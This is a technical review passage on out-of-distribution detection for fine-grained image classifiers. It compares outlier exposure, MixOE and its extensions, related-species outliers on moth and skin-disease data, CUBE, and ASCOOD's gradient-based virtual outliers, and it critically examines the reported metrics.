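*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) mainly proposes a way to make outliers from the training images, but it also independently tests MixOE. For comparison, Regmi trained classifiers with outlier exposure and MixOE on aircraft and cars, using SUN, a dataset of scenes, as the outliers. The table shows results on held-out classes as percentages, with the spread across runs after the ± sign. Lower is better for FPR95 and higher is better for AUROC.

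| Method | Aircraft, FPR95 | Aircraft, AUROC | Car, FPR95 | Car, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.8 ± 5.7 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 58.2 ± 1.0 | 87.1 ± 0.2 |
| OE | 56.8 ± 2.0 | 82.9 ± 0.5 | 60.3 ± 3.0 | 85.6 ± 1.7 |
| MixOE | 70.6 ± 12.2 | 83.5 ± 2.4 | 42.0 ± 0.7 | 90.2 ± 0.2 |

On Car, the rerun's results match the original study's. MixOE lowered FPR95 by 16 points with very little spread, while outlier exposure was no better than the baseline.

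The Aircraft result is inconclusive. MixOE had the best AUROC of the three methods but the worst FPR95, which was 6.8 points worse than the baseline's, a gap smaller than its spread of 12.2 points. Outlier exposure beat the baseline on both measures, which it had not done in the original Aircraft environment. The choice of the 10 held-out classes could explain the difference.

It is unclear which score produced the Car figures. In its results for unrelated pictures, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* labels outlier exposure and MixOE on Car with NNGuide, a score that also uses the nearest training images. If the figures for held-out cars use NNGuide too, the fair baseline is NNGuide without outliers, which had an FPR95 of 61.1%. MixOE's advantage would then be 19 points instead of 16, so the conclusion for Car holds either way.

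Even when subtracted from 100, these FPR95 values are not directly comparable with the original TNR95 values. Regmi held out different classes and used only one set of them per dataset, whereas the original averages cover three. The outliers were scenes rather than a broad collection of web images. Regmi also trained for 30 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, instead of 90 passes at 0.001, on images of 448 by 448 pixels.

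The meaning of FPR95 is also unclear, because the paper describes it in two ways. One passage describes a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, which matches the definition used so far. Another describes a lower FPR95 as fewer known images mistaken for unknown ones, which is how the original outlier exposure paper used the term. Under the second definition, the numbers can't be converted to TNR95. Comparisons within the table are still valid, because every row presumably uses the same definition.

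Regmi's results for unrelated pictures also need care, because SUN is also one of the five test sets. The other four are a cleaner test. On Aircraft, outlier exposure and MixOE both had an FPR95 below 2% on each of those four, compared with 27% to 35% for the baseline. Training on scenes therefore helped with other kinds of unrelated images.

MixOE did much worse with small images of everyday classes. Regmi trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from the start, with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, and tested them on unrelated datasets.

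| Known classes | MSP | OE | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.9 | 19.5 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.5 | 46.8 | 68.8 |

The figures are average FPR95, as percentages. MixOE was worse than using no outliers. This extends the pattern on Bird, where mixing made the model somewhat worse at rejecting unrelated pictures. The training procedure was different, though, and the original study only fine-tuned. A builder who mainly expects unrelated inputs has little reason to choose MixOE over the simpler method.

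### Two extensions of MixOE

*Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection* (2023) distinguishes the granularity of the known classes from that of the unknown inputs and proposes two new metrics for fine-grained performance. TernaryMixOE, its extension of MixOE, improves performance only at the finest-grained level. The paper leaves open how to measure granularity, so which unknowns count as finest-grained depends on how the test builder grades them.

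Logit MixOE, from Shinohara and colleagues, moves the mixing from the pixels to the classifier's outputs. Write z(x) for the list of logits that the network computes for an image. The method passes the known image and the outlier through the network separately and then mixes the results:

$$\tilde{z} = \lambda\, z(x_{\text{in}}) + (1-\lambda)\, z(x_{\text{out}}).$$

The loss compares the softmax of these mixed logits with the same soft target as in MixOE. A second term, the consistency loss, also blends the two images and penalises any difference between the logits of the blend and the blend of the logits:

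$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \big\lVert \tilde{z} - z(\tilde{x}) \big\rVert_2 .$$

This distance is small if the outputs change steadily along the path from bird to sofa, and large if they jump suddenly. Shinohara and colleagues expected smoother outputs near the boundary to help detect unknowns that resemble the known classes. They tested both losses on Bird, Aircraft and Butterfly, and also added the consistency loss to ordinary MixOE. These are their Bird results with α = 1, as percentages.

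| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 84.9 | 99.3 | 3.5 |
| MixOE with consistency loss | 79.6 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| Logit MixOE | 82.8 | 97.6 | 12.8 |
| Logit MixOE with consistency loss | 81.5 | 99.8 | 0.8 |

The gap of almost 20 points between these numbers and the original MixOE result casts doubt on whether the unknowns were held-out species, and the paper's other figures strengthen that doubt. If the unknowns were held-out species, these numbers would mean that the problem of unseen birds is solved.

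The clearest sign is in the Aircraft results. Each original split has at most 333 photographs of held-out aircraft, so if FPR95 is the share of them accepted as known, the smallest possible value above zero is 1/333, or 0.30%. The paper lists 0.17%, which is 1/576. Its other Aircraft figures also fit a denominator of 576, including accuracies such as 88.72%, which is 511/576. Nearly all the Bird figures are fractions of 800, and the Butterfly figures are fractions of 768.

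These three numbers match the sizes of the original study's validation sets, used for tuning, if incomplete batches are dropped. In the first split, the sets contain 604 images for Aircraft, 809 for Bird and 798 for Butterfly. Dividing each set into batches of 32 and dropping the incomplete last batch leaves exactly 576, 800 and 768. The original procedure uses spare images from the filtered WebVision collection as the unknowns for validation.

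Shinohara and colleagues therefore probably measured how well each method rejects more web images of the kind it had trained on. An AUROC of 99% would be unsurprising on such images, since MixOE had already done almost as well on coarse-grained unknowns. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it depends on how FPR95 is defined here. If FPR95 counts known images wrongly rejected, its denominators would give only the number of known images, and the unknowns could be something else. The 20-point gap in AUROC would then still need an explanation. Until someone scores these networks on held-out species, the results shouldn't appear in the same table as the original ones.

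The accuracy figures don't depend on which unknowns were used. Adding the consistency loss to MixOE reduced accuracy on Bird from 84.9% to 79.6%, or 42 more errors among 800 photographs. With α = 5, which makes most blends nearly half and half, accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Logit MixOE's accuracy fell by 1.3 points at α = 1. But on Aircraft, the consistency loss raised accuracy for both methods at α = 1.

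Shinohara and colleagues attribute the poorer result on Bird to the size of the logits. The consistency loss makes the logits smaller overall and pulls those of the outliers towards zero, near the centre of the known data, so it may also shrink the differences between known species.

The two losses also conflict. Suppose an outlier's logits are all equal and the known image's true species leads by g. The lead in the mixed logits is then λg. But matching the soft targets for 200 species requires a lead of 3.1 at λ = 0.1, 5.3 at 0.5 and 7.5 at 0.9, so g would have to be about 31, 11 and 8 respectively. No single value fits all the blends, and the consistency loss carries the resulting compromise over to the blended images. This may contribute to the errors on Bird, although it doesn't explain why they don't occur on Aircraft, which has 90 classes.

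## Using real images of related classes as outliers

Outliers can be real images of species that are outside the known list but belong to the same genus or family as known ones. They show a bird classifier unfamiliar birds more directly than a blend of a robin and a sofa, which contains only part of a bird. The largest test of this idea used moths from three regions. Related outliers clearly helped in the region with the fewest training images, but did little to help detect new local species in the other two.

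### Where images of relatives come from

The outlier pictures only need to show species similar to the ones that will turn up later, not those exact species. For well-studied groups, such pictures are plentiful. Chen and colleagues collected theirs from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which pools records from platforms such as iNaturalist and has images of museum specimens. Of 46,983 accepted moth species, 28,388 had at least five usable pictures.

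Coverage can be much poorer in the tropics. The moths photographed in Panama for Open-Insect included 74 named species outside the known classes. Only 25 of them appeared in the GBIF collection, according to an earlier version of the Open-Insect paper, *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025). Partly identified pictures are risky as outliers. Experts could often identify the rare insects in *TerraIncognita* only to order or family. If some known species are owlet moths, a picture labeled only "owlet moth" may show one of them, and using it as an outlier would teach the classifier to reject that species.

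A car classifier can train on images of older or rival models that aren't on its list as outliers, but there are no images of models that haven't been built yet. For rare diseases, images exist but are scarce. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used 14,427 cases of skin disease. Only 26 conditions had at least 100 cases each. The other 199 conditions made up about a fifth of all cases, and some had only one case. These conditions have too few cases for a classifier to learn each one reliably, but their images can still serve as outliers.

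### Open-Insect with and without related outliers

For each region, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the known moths. They then fine-tuned it for 30 more passes, adding 20 images of each auxiliary species.

Besides existing methods, they tested two of their own, NovelBranch and Extended. Both keep the classification layer for the K known species and add a second layer that uses the same features. In NovelBranch, the second layer has K + 1 outputs, and all auxiliary species share the extra one. In Extended, every auxiliary species has its own output. Training minimises the classification loss of both layers. The detector takes its score from the first layer alone, so the second layer affects detection only by changing the shared features.

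The table shows AUROC as a percentage. The Australian moths stand in for introduced species.

| Region | Unknowns | Confidence, no outliers | OE | EnergyOE | MixOE | NovelBranch | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | local moths | 86.7 | 79.8 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| Northeastern North America | Australian moths | 93.6 | 86.3 | 95.1 | 92.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
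| Northeastern North America | other creatures | 94.3 | 90.1 | 92.5 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 86.1 |
| Western Europe | local moths | 86.0 | 75.4 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 82.6 |
| Western Europe | Australian moths | 93.2 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 91.9 |
| Western Europe | other creatures | 94.5 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| Central America | local moths | 86.7 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
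| Central America | Australian moths | 88.0 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Central America | other creatures | 89.0 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 89.3 |

Differences of under a point mean little here. The confidence figures are averages over three networks, but Chen and colleagues ran each outlier method only once. They also tried four scores with most of these methods and generally reported the one that did best on the test, which favours the outlier methods slightly.

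EnergyOE, the best method overall, gained 3.3 points on local moths in Central America and 0.7 points in North America, but lost 1.4 points in Europe. The Central American dataset has about 72,000 training images of 636 known species, while the other two regions each have at least 870,000 images of about 2,500 species. A network that can separate 2,500 similar moth species may already have most of the features that distinguish a new species, so auxiliary moths add less. Most fine-grained datasets are closer in size to the Central American one, or smaller.

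In all three regions, EnergyOE helped more with Australian moths than with local ones. This may be because the auxiliary moths exclude species recorded in and around the region, so they mostly come from elsewhere.

Plain outlier exposure lost 7 points on local moths in North America and almost 11 in Europe. It also reduced accuracy on the known species by 4.4 and 4.8 points. A likely reason is manifold intrusion, since the network cannot lower its confidence in an auxiliary moth without also lowering it for known moths with similar features.

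Chen and colleagues also compared related and unrelated outliers directly by training EnergyOE for Central America with Tiny ImageNet images as outliers instead of moths. The first row of this table shows results for the maximum logit without outlier training.

| Outliers | Local moths | Australian moths | Other creatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 87.9 | 91.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.3 | 88.2 | 93.9 |
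| Auxiliary moths | 90.1 | 93.7 | 91.3 |

The everyday images improved detection only for creatures that weren't moths, and the auxiliary moths improved it only for other moths. Anyone who expects both kinds of unknown should probably train with both kinds of outlier, although this experiment didn't test a mixture.

Detection of local moths also improved as the number of auxiliary species rose, with the total fixed at 80,000 images. For a given number of images, it is therefore better to include more related species with fewer images of each.

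### A uniform target, one extra class or many

If the outliers have labels, a builder can choose between three training targets. The uniform target of outlier exposure ignores the labels and adds no outputs. A second option puts all outliers into one extra "unknown" class, and a third gives each auxiliary class its own output. With extra outputs, the detector can use their total probability as a sign of novelty:

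$$p_{\text{out}}(x) = \sum_{c \in \text{auxiliary}} p_c(x).$$

Roy and colleagues compared all three on skin disease images. They used 26 common conditions as the known classes, 68 rare ones as training outliers, and 65 other rare ones as the unknown classes at test time.

| Use of the 68 rare conditions | AUROC | Accuracy on known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None (confidence) | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| Uniform target | 72.9 | 68.2 |
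| One extra class | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| 68 extra classes | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| 68 extra classes and a group loss | 79.4 | 74.0 |

Separate classes probably help because 68 different diseases have little in common that would define a single class. An unseen rash doesn't have to match any one of them, because p_out adds up their probabilities. If the model gives three rare conditions a probability of 25% each, p_out is 75%.

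The group loss in the last row encourages this. It adds λ times −log p_out for an outlier and λ times −log(1 − p_out) for a known condition, so choosing the wrong outlier class is penalized less than choosing a known condition. λ has to be small. AUROC was 79.4% with λ = 0.1 but fell to 71.3% with λ = 1, and accuracy fell to 50.5%. Part of the extra classes' advantage over the uniform target may also come from the score, since Roy and colleagues used confidence for the uniform target and p_out for the rows with extra classes.

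*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) found the opposite, with a single extra class doing worse throughout than a loss with a uniform target. However, outliers were given less weight in training when the extra class was used than when the uniform target was. The uniform target also noticeably reduced accuracy on the known classes when the outliers closely resembled them, as it did for the moths.

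On Open-Insect, the ranking of methods depended on the starting weights. When networks were trained from scratch on the Central American data, outlier exposure beat both NovelBranch and Extended on local moths. When the networks started from ImageNet weights, NovelBranch reached 92.1% and Extended 91.2%, compared with 89.2% for outlier exposure and 89.0% for the best score without outliers. In all three regions, Extended classified known species slightly more accurately than the classifier trained without outliers, while outlier exposure classified them less accurately. Giving outliers separate classes therefore seems the better first choice when labels are available and the network is pretrained.

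An extra class seems to have a far larger advantage in the plant-disease study *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*. The study's known classes are healthy apple leaves and four leaf diseases. On pictures of flowers, FPR95 was 0.1% with an extra class, 84.7% with outlier exposure and 21.2% with EnergyOE. On pictures of cars, it was 0%, 55.1% and 30.6%, respectively.

The study's outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects that standard ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel. These images are hard for a general classifier, but they are unrelated to the known classes and look nothing like a diseased apple leaf. The test unknowns were flowers, cars and textures, so a network could reject them all by learning what an apple leaf looks like. The study set aside the leaf dataset's rarer classes and did not test on any unseen leaf disease.

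The network with the extra class also started again from ImageNet weights and had an independent yes-or-no output for each class, whereas outlier exposure fine-tuned an ordinary classifier. Independent outputs alone, without any outliers, raised AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%, close to the 82.6% of outlier exposure. (The 41.5% may be a scoring error, because the paper's text gives 0.58 for the same classifier, about what reversing the score would produce.) The study therefore supports using an extra class to reject unrelated pictures, but it provides no evidence about detecting new diseases.

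### CUBE and boundaries around each known species

A classifier is likely to confuse an auxiliary hawk-moth with only a few known hawk-moths, but a uniform target treats it as equally unlike every known species. CUBE, a method from Tan and colleagues, therefore concentrates the training on the few species the classifier is likely to confuse with the outlier.

1. For each known species, keep several anchors, which are running averages of the features of its training images.
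2. Compare each auxiliary image u with the anchors and find the K known species it most resembles. Call this set N(u).
3. Penalise the total probability that the classifier gives to those species:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}} = -\log\Big(1 - \sum_{c \in N(u)} p_c(u)\Big).$$

Auxiliary images closer to a known species get more weight.

4. Give each known species c a second logit e_c, called its exit, which competes only with the species' ordinary logit z_c:

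$$\pi_c = \frac{e^{e_c}}{e^{z_c} + e^{e_c}}.$$

Train π_c towards 0 on images of species c, and towards 1 on auxiliary images that have c among their nearest species.

5. Blend the features of known and auxiliary images, and train the known species' exit to match the auxiliary image's share of the blend.
6. Draw images of the same auxiliary species together in feature space, and store their average as a reference for use after training.

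Suppose the model gives an auxiliary moth probabilities of 70% and 20% for its two nearest known species. With K = 2, the loss in step 3 is −log 0.1, or 2.3. If training cuts each probability to 5%, the loss falls to 0.11. The remaining 90% must go to other known species, because the softmax has no output for "none of these". The loss would be just as low even if all 90% went to one unrelated moth species.

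The exits don't have this problem. If a species has a logit of 8, π_c is 0.7% with an exit of 3 and 88% with an exit of 10, whatever the logits of the other species.

At test time, CUBE combines several signs of novelty, including low confidence, high exit values for the most likely species, and a closer match to a stored auxiliary species than to the predicted one. It also uses BioCLIP, a general species model, to check whether the image fits the predicted species' scientific name. A variant, CUBE-E, also uses the location where the photograph was taken.

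Tan and colleagues tested CUBE on Open-Insect's Central American data with a newer network, ConvNeXt-T, and larger images. The table gives AUROC for the three kinds of unknown. FDBD, a score based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, performed best on local moths without auxiliary species.

| Method | Local moths | Australian moths | Other creatures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
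| FDBD, no outliers | 92.7 | 94.3 | 96.2 | 93.7 |
| NovelBranch | 94.0 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 94.2 |
| MixOE | 95.0 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 |
| Extended | 95.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 94.4 |
| CUBE | 95.8 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 94.9 |
| CUBE-E | 96.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 95.2 |

CUBE beats Extended by 0.8 points on local moths, a small but statistically significant difference over five matched runs. The comparison leaves out plain outlier exposure and EnergyOE, the strongest earlier method for Central American networks trained from scratch.

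Most of CUBE's benefit came from its simplest part, the penalty in step 3, which raised AUROC on local moths from 92.9% to 94.9%, matching MixOE and Extended. The exits and blended features added 0.7 points, and everything else in CUBE added about 0.2. A developer could start with the penalty or with Extended, and add the rest of CUBE only if a small gain justifies the work.

The gain from using location on Australian moths is partly an artefact of the test. The known species come from Central America, so a photograph's Australian coordinates are enough to identify the moth as novel. A moth introduced to Central America would be photographed there, and its location would look normal.

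### Species on neither list

One objection to training on labelled unknowns is that the detector learns to recognise only those unknowns. *Automated echocardiography view classification and quality assessment with recognition of unknown views*, a study of heart ultrasound, acknowledges that training an extra class on the unknown views effectively turns them into "known unknowns".

The objection is right about tests that use the same classes for training and testing, but none of the 65 test conditions in the skin-disease test appeared in training. AUROC on them rose with the number of other rare conditions in training, from 73.1% with 17 to 79.4% with all 68. The number of cases rose too, so the variety of conditions may not be the only cause. Roy and colleagues add that a deployed system will sometimes encounter conditions from its outlier list, so their test may understate its performance.

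The test species in Open-Insect are also absent from the auxiliary set, though some have close relatives in it. For example, the North American auxiliary set includes *Abagrotis trigona*, a relative of the test unknown *Abagrotis magnicupida*. But in Central America, 952 of the 1,724 local unknowns belong to genera with no known species. The auxiliary set omits these genera, so the network never saw them in training. The improvement there is therefore unlikely to come only from recognising genera in the auxiliary set.

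The Panama moths are a harder test because many are probably new to science. The earlier version of the paper set each threshold so that the detector flagged 95% of the simulated local unknowns. The counts below are calculated from the percentages it reports. The last column covers species that are probably undescribed, and the percentages for these are consistent with a total of 117 photographs.

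| Starting weights | Method | Related outliers | Unknowns flagged, of 197 | Known moths flagged by mistake | Probably undescribed, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Confidence adjusted for class frequency | no | 192 | 37 | 2 |
| Random | LogitNorm | no | 188 | 36 | 2 |
| Random | EnergyOE | yes | 178 | 36 | 7 |
| ImageNet | Relative Mahalanobis | no | 183 | 26 | 3 |
| ImageNet | LogitNorm | no | 189 | 36 | 1 |
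| ImageNet | NovelBranch | yes | 188 | 35 | 2 |

Related outliers did not help here. EnergyOE detected 14 fewer unknowns than adjusted confidence, with almost the same number of false alarms. NovelBranch did no better than LogitNorm, a training method that limits the size of the logits and uses no outliers, although its AUROC had been 3.6 points higher than LogitNorm's on the simulated local moths. The sample is small, but these results suggest that a gain on simulated unknowns may not carry over to real ones.

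Tan and colleagues found a small gain on the same 197 photographs. AUROC was 94.4% for FDBD, 94.3% for NovelBranch, 95.5% for Extended and 96.1% for CUBE. CUBE-E scored 95.7%, slightly below CUBE, as one would expect if location helps mainly with moths photographed on another continent. The known images in this test came from GBIF rather than Panama, so differences between the two sources may have inflated all the detectors' scores.

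Even CUBE would raise many false alarms. Its FPR95 on these photographs was 16.1%, which appears to mean the share of known images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unknowns. On that reading, CUBE would wrongly flag about 2,900 of the 18,163 known test images while catching about 187 of the 197 Panama moths.

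## Making outliers from the training images

A builder who has no pictures of related species can make outliers from the training photographs instead. The aim is to alter a photograph of a robin on a branch so that it keeps the branch, the light and the general look but loses whatever identifies the bird as a robin. Such a virtual outlier should lie much closer to the known classes than a picture of a sofa does. Regmi's ASCOOD method makes these images by altering the pixels that matter most to the classifier. It improved detection of unseen aircraft and cars, although the ablations suggest that destroying a class's identifying marks is not enough to produce the gain.

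### Pushing an image up its own gradient

Nobody has labelled which pixels identify a class, so ASCOOD estimates this from the network during training. For an image x of class y, it computes how the logit of the true class changes with each pixel value:

$$G = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x}.$$

The values of G tend to be large on the bird and small on the background. Each training step then goes as follows.

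1. Compute G for every known image in the batch.
2. Keep the 10% of values that are largest in size, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply the result by a number α and add it to the image, which gives the virtual outlier x′.
4. Train the network to classify the original images correctly and to be uncertain about the virtual outliers.

The method therefore needs no stored outliers, only some extra computation for each batch.

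Adding the gradient changes the identifying pixels most, but it also raises the true class's logit. For a small step,

$$z_y(x + \alpha G) \approx z_y(x) + \alpha \lVert G \rVert^2.$$

Adding the gradient raises the logit, so the network becomes more confident about an image that Regmi wants it to reject. This makes the image a hard outlier. Subtracting the gradient distorts the image just as much but lowers the logit, so the outlier is easier to detect.

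These two aims conflict to some extent. A small step reliably raises the logit but may leave the bird recognisable. A large step can destroy the bird, but the approximation no longer holds, so the logit may not rise. Regmi describes α as sufficiently high, and on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, it falls from 300 to 30 during training. But for aircraft and cars, Regmi lists a value of only 0.1, or 1 in another passage. These values aren't directly comparable between datasets, because the change to a pixel depends on the size of the gradient as well as α. Still, it is doubtful that the altered aircraft and cars lose their identifying marks.

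The size of the step mattered on Waterbirds, where the unknowns are landscapes without birds. FPR95 was 35.7% with α fixed at 10, 15.9% at 100 and 17.9% at 300. Outliers too close to the known images still show a known bird, while those too far away are easy to reject. The falling schedule reduced FPR95 to 11.4%, but it didn't help on aircraft or cars.

### Training for uncertainty with standardised features

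The training loss for one known image and its virtual outlier is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x')\,\log\big(K\,p_k(x')\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction and a uniform distribution over the K classes. Like the outlier exposure loss, it is lowest when all classes are equally likely. Regmi's Proposition 1 gives the term's gradient with respect to the logit of class k as p_k − 1/K, where p_k is the predicted probability of that class. This is the gradient of cross-entropy to a uniform target. The gradient of the KL term as written is p_k(log p_k + H), where H is the entropy of the prediction.

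Regmi uses the proposition to argue that the two terms can get out of balance. Suppose a classifier with 150 car classes gives the true class a probability of 99% on both a known image and its virtual outlier. The proposition's formula then gives a gradient on that class's logit of −0.01 for the known image and 0.98 for the outlier, so the outlier has almost a hundred times as much influence. At a probability of 70%, the gradients are −0.30 and 0.69, so a less confident network keeps learning more from the known images than a more confident one does.

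To limit overconfidence, ASCOOD standardises each feature vector before the last layer. It subtracts the average of the vector's m entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by a constant σ:

$$\tilde h_u = \sigma\,\frac{h_u - \bar h}{s_h}, \qquad \lVert \tilde h \rVert = \sigma\sqrt{m-1}.$$

Every image then has a feature vector of the same length. For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, σ = 0.5 gives a length of 22.6. The network can no longer raise its confidence by making the features larger, but it can still do so by increasing the last layer's weights.

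The weight λ was 1 on both fine-grained datasets. Raising it to 10 reduced AUROC on unseen cars to 50%, the same as random guessing.

### Results on unseen aircraft and cars

ASCOOD had the lowest FPR95 in Regmi's comparison on both held-out aircraft (47.9%) and held-out cars (40.8%). The comparison also includes the rerun of outlier exposure and MixOE. MixOE came close on cars, with 42.0%, but it needed a set of scene photographs as outliers. Again, these figures can't be safely converted to TNR95 because the paper describes FPR95 in two different ways.

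For the headline figures, Regmi used NNGuide as the score for aircraft and Relation for cars, both of which compare a test image with training images, rather than confidence. The following table separates the effect of the training from that of the score, giving FPR95 and then AUROC as percentages.

| Unknowns | Score | Ordinary training | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | confidence | 63.8 / 80.5 | 53.0 / 86.2 |
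| Aircraft | NNGuide | 52.2 / 85.1 | 47.9 / 89.8 |
| Car | confidence | 58.2 / 87.1 | 51.4 / 90.5 |
| Car | Relation | 56.3 / 86.8 | 40.8 / 91.9 |

ASCOOD's training lowered FPR95 with every score, by 4 to 16 points. On aircraft, the 4-point gain with NNGuide is smaller than the spread between runs (5.4 points for ASCOOD), but the AUROC gain is clearer. Some scores also did well when applied to an ordinary classifier, with an FPR95 as low as 50.8% on aircraft and 45.5% on cars, so ASCOOD beats the best alternative that needs no outliers by only 3 to 5 points.

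ASCOOD also improved the rejection of unrelated pictures without training on any. With NNGuide, the aircraft classifier's average FPR95 on five sets of them fell from 10.3% to 0.6%, about the same as with outlier exposure. For cars, the best score depends on the kind of unknown image. NNGuide reduced FPR95 on unrelated pictures to 0.1%, compared with 4.3% for Relation, the score that produced the headline result on unseen cars.

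Classification accuracy rose from 87.9% to 89.6% on aircraft and from 92.7% to 94.2% on cars, so part of the benefit may come from regularisation, as with MixOE.

### Why the direction of the change matters

Regmi compared adding the gradient, subtracting it, and shuffling the pixels where it is largest. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC on held-out classes.

| Virtual outlier | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
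| Add the gradient | 47.9 / 89.8 | 40.8 / 91.9 |
| Subtract the gradient | 50.2 / 83.6 | 60.2 / 86.3 |
| Shuffle the pixels | 48.0 / 83.9 | 63.8 / 85.4 |

On cars, reversing the direction of the change raised FPR95 by 19 points. For a given image and network, adding and subtracting alter the same pixels by the same amounts, so the size of the change can't explain the difference. Shuffling comes closest to the original aim, since it scrambles the identifying pixels and leaves the others unchanged. Yet on cars, a classifier trained with shuffled outliers did worse than one trained without outliers when both used the same score.

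This supports using hard outliers, because a network soon becomes uncertain about a scrambled car image and then learns little more from it. Training on shuffled images did teach the car classifier to reject unrelated pictures, with an FPR95 of 2.1%, much as ordinary outlier exposure does.

The evidence on aircraft is weaker because all three methods had nearly the same FPR95. Adding the gradient clearly improved only AUROC, by 6 points.

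Keeping the background intact seems to matter little. When ASCOOD changed every pixel instead of 10% of the values, FPR95 was 48.5% on aircraft and 43.0% on cars, 0.5 and 2.2 points worse. This test is not decisive, since the gradient is already small over most of the background.

Standardising the features made a large difference. The next table shows results with the gradient added and three treatments of the feature vector.

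| Feature vector | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.2 / 88.7 | 54.9 / 90.2 |
| Scaled to length one | 54.3 / 85.7 | 51.9 / 89.7 |
| Standardised | 47.9 / 89.8 | 40.8 / 91.9 |

Compared with scaling to length one, standardising lowered FPR95 by 12% on aircraft and 21% on cars in relative terms. (The paper's text gives 19% and 31%, which don't match its own table.)

Training with hard outliers and unchanged features gave an FPR95 of 54.9% on cars, barely better than the 56.3% for ordinary training with the same scoring method. Standardised features with easy outliers did no better than ordinary training. The large gain on cars appeared only when Regmi combined hard outliers with standardised features.

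Two further runs would help explain it. One would standardise the features without using outliers, and the other would replace the gradient with random noise of the same size. Regmi tested noise on other datasets but not on aircraft or cars.

### Sampling features, generating pictures and using backgrounds

Other methods make virtual outliers in feature space instead of altering an image's pixels. VOS (2022) models each known class as a Gaussian cloud of feature vectors, samples points from the sparse outer parts of the clouds, and trains the network to treat them as unknown. NPOS, by Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), drops the assumption about the clouds' shape and samples near known images at the edge of the data.

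Sampling in feature space is attractive in theory because a sampled point, unlike a blend of a bird and a sofa, could represent a complete bird with an unusually long bill. But the point might also correspond to no possible photograph, and it can't represent a difference that the network's features ignore.

Dream-OOD, by Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), produces actual pictures. It learns a space that links the known images to text, samples unlikely points from it, and turns them into images with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Regmi objects that this is slow and depends on what the generator learned from outside data. Another risk for a bird classifier is that the generator draws a species from the known list or the test set.

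Regmi tested VOS and NPOS on the fine-grained datasets and all three methods on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The unknowns for ImageNet were hard classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The table again gives FPR95 and AUROC.

| Method | Aircraft | Car | Hard ImageNet unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, no outliers | 63.8 / 80.5 | 58.2 / 87.1 | 58.3 / 80.9 |
| VOS | 57.3 / 85.4 | 63.2 / 86.4 | 62.5 / 79.6 |
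| NPOS | 68.7 / 72.0 | 89.1 / 56.0 | 58.8 / 80.2 |
| Dream-OOD | not tested | not tested | 55.7 / 83.3 |
| ASCOOD | 47.9 / 89.8 | 40.8 / 91.9 | 57.9 / 81.7 |

VOS beat confidence on aircraft but not on cars. The energy score, which VOS is built around, did better than VOS on both datasets without using any outliers. Its FPR95 was 51.2% on aircraft and 59.4% on cars.

The gap between easy and hard unknowns is largest for NPOS. Its FPR95 for the car classifier was 0.6% on unrelated pictures and 89.1% on unseen cars. The virtual outliers may not be the cause, because CIDER, which also trains the features to form compact clusters but makes no virtual outliers, had almost the same results. Compact clusters of known cars evidently help little if unseen cars fall inside them.

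On the hard ImageNet classes, Dream-OOD was slightly better than ASCOOD with its usual loss. Regmi reports a higher AUROC for ASCOOD, 83.9%, but the appendix shows that this came from a version with an energy loss. That version did worse than the usual one on aircraft and cars.

The background of each photograph is a simpler source of outliers. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2023) erase the object from a training image and use a diffusion model to fill the gap with something that suits the scene. They tested this on small images of everyday classes. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid generating images. Before its final averaging step, the network has a separate feature vector for each patch of the image. If the network's predicted probability of the true class for a patch is below a small threshold, such as 1%, the method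 treats the patch as background and penalises its feature vector for exceeding a set length.

With 100 ImageNet classes as known, this reduced average FPR95 on unrelated datasets to 31.8%, compared with 36.1% for NPOS. Ye and colleagues did not test it on held-out fine-grained classes, and there are reasons to expect a smaller improvement there. A network trained to ignore the branch may rely more on the bird's features, but its training includes no unfamiliar birds. The patch test could also fail when many species share a feature. The network might assign the true species a very low probability based on a patch of plain brown wing, and the method would then suppress that part of the bird as background.

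### A damaged bird is not a new species

An unseen species such as a thrush has its own identifying marks and a complete bill, breast and wings that fit together, but a virtual outlier made by destroying a robin's marks carries traces of the alteration. The network could learn to detect those traces, just as classifiers in the original work on outlier exposure memorised added noise. ASCOOD makes this harder because its gradients change as the network learns, and the results on real aircraft and cars show that the network learned more than how to detect alterations.

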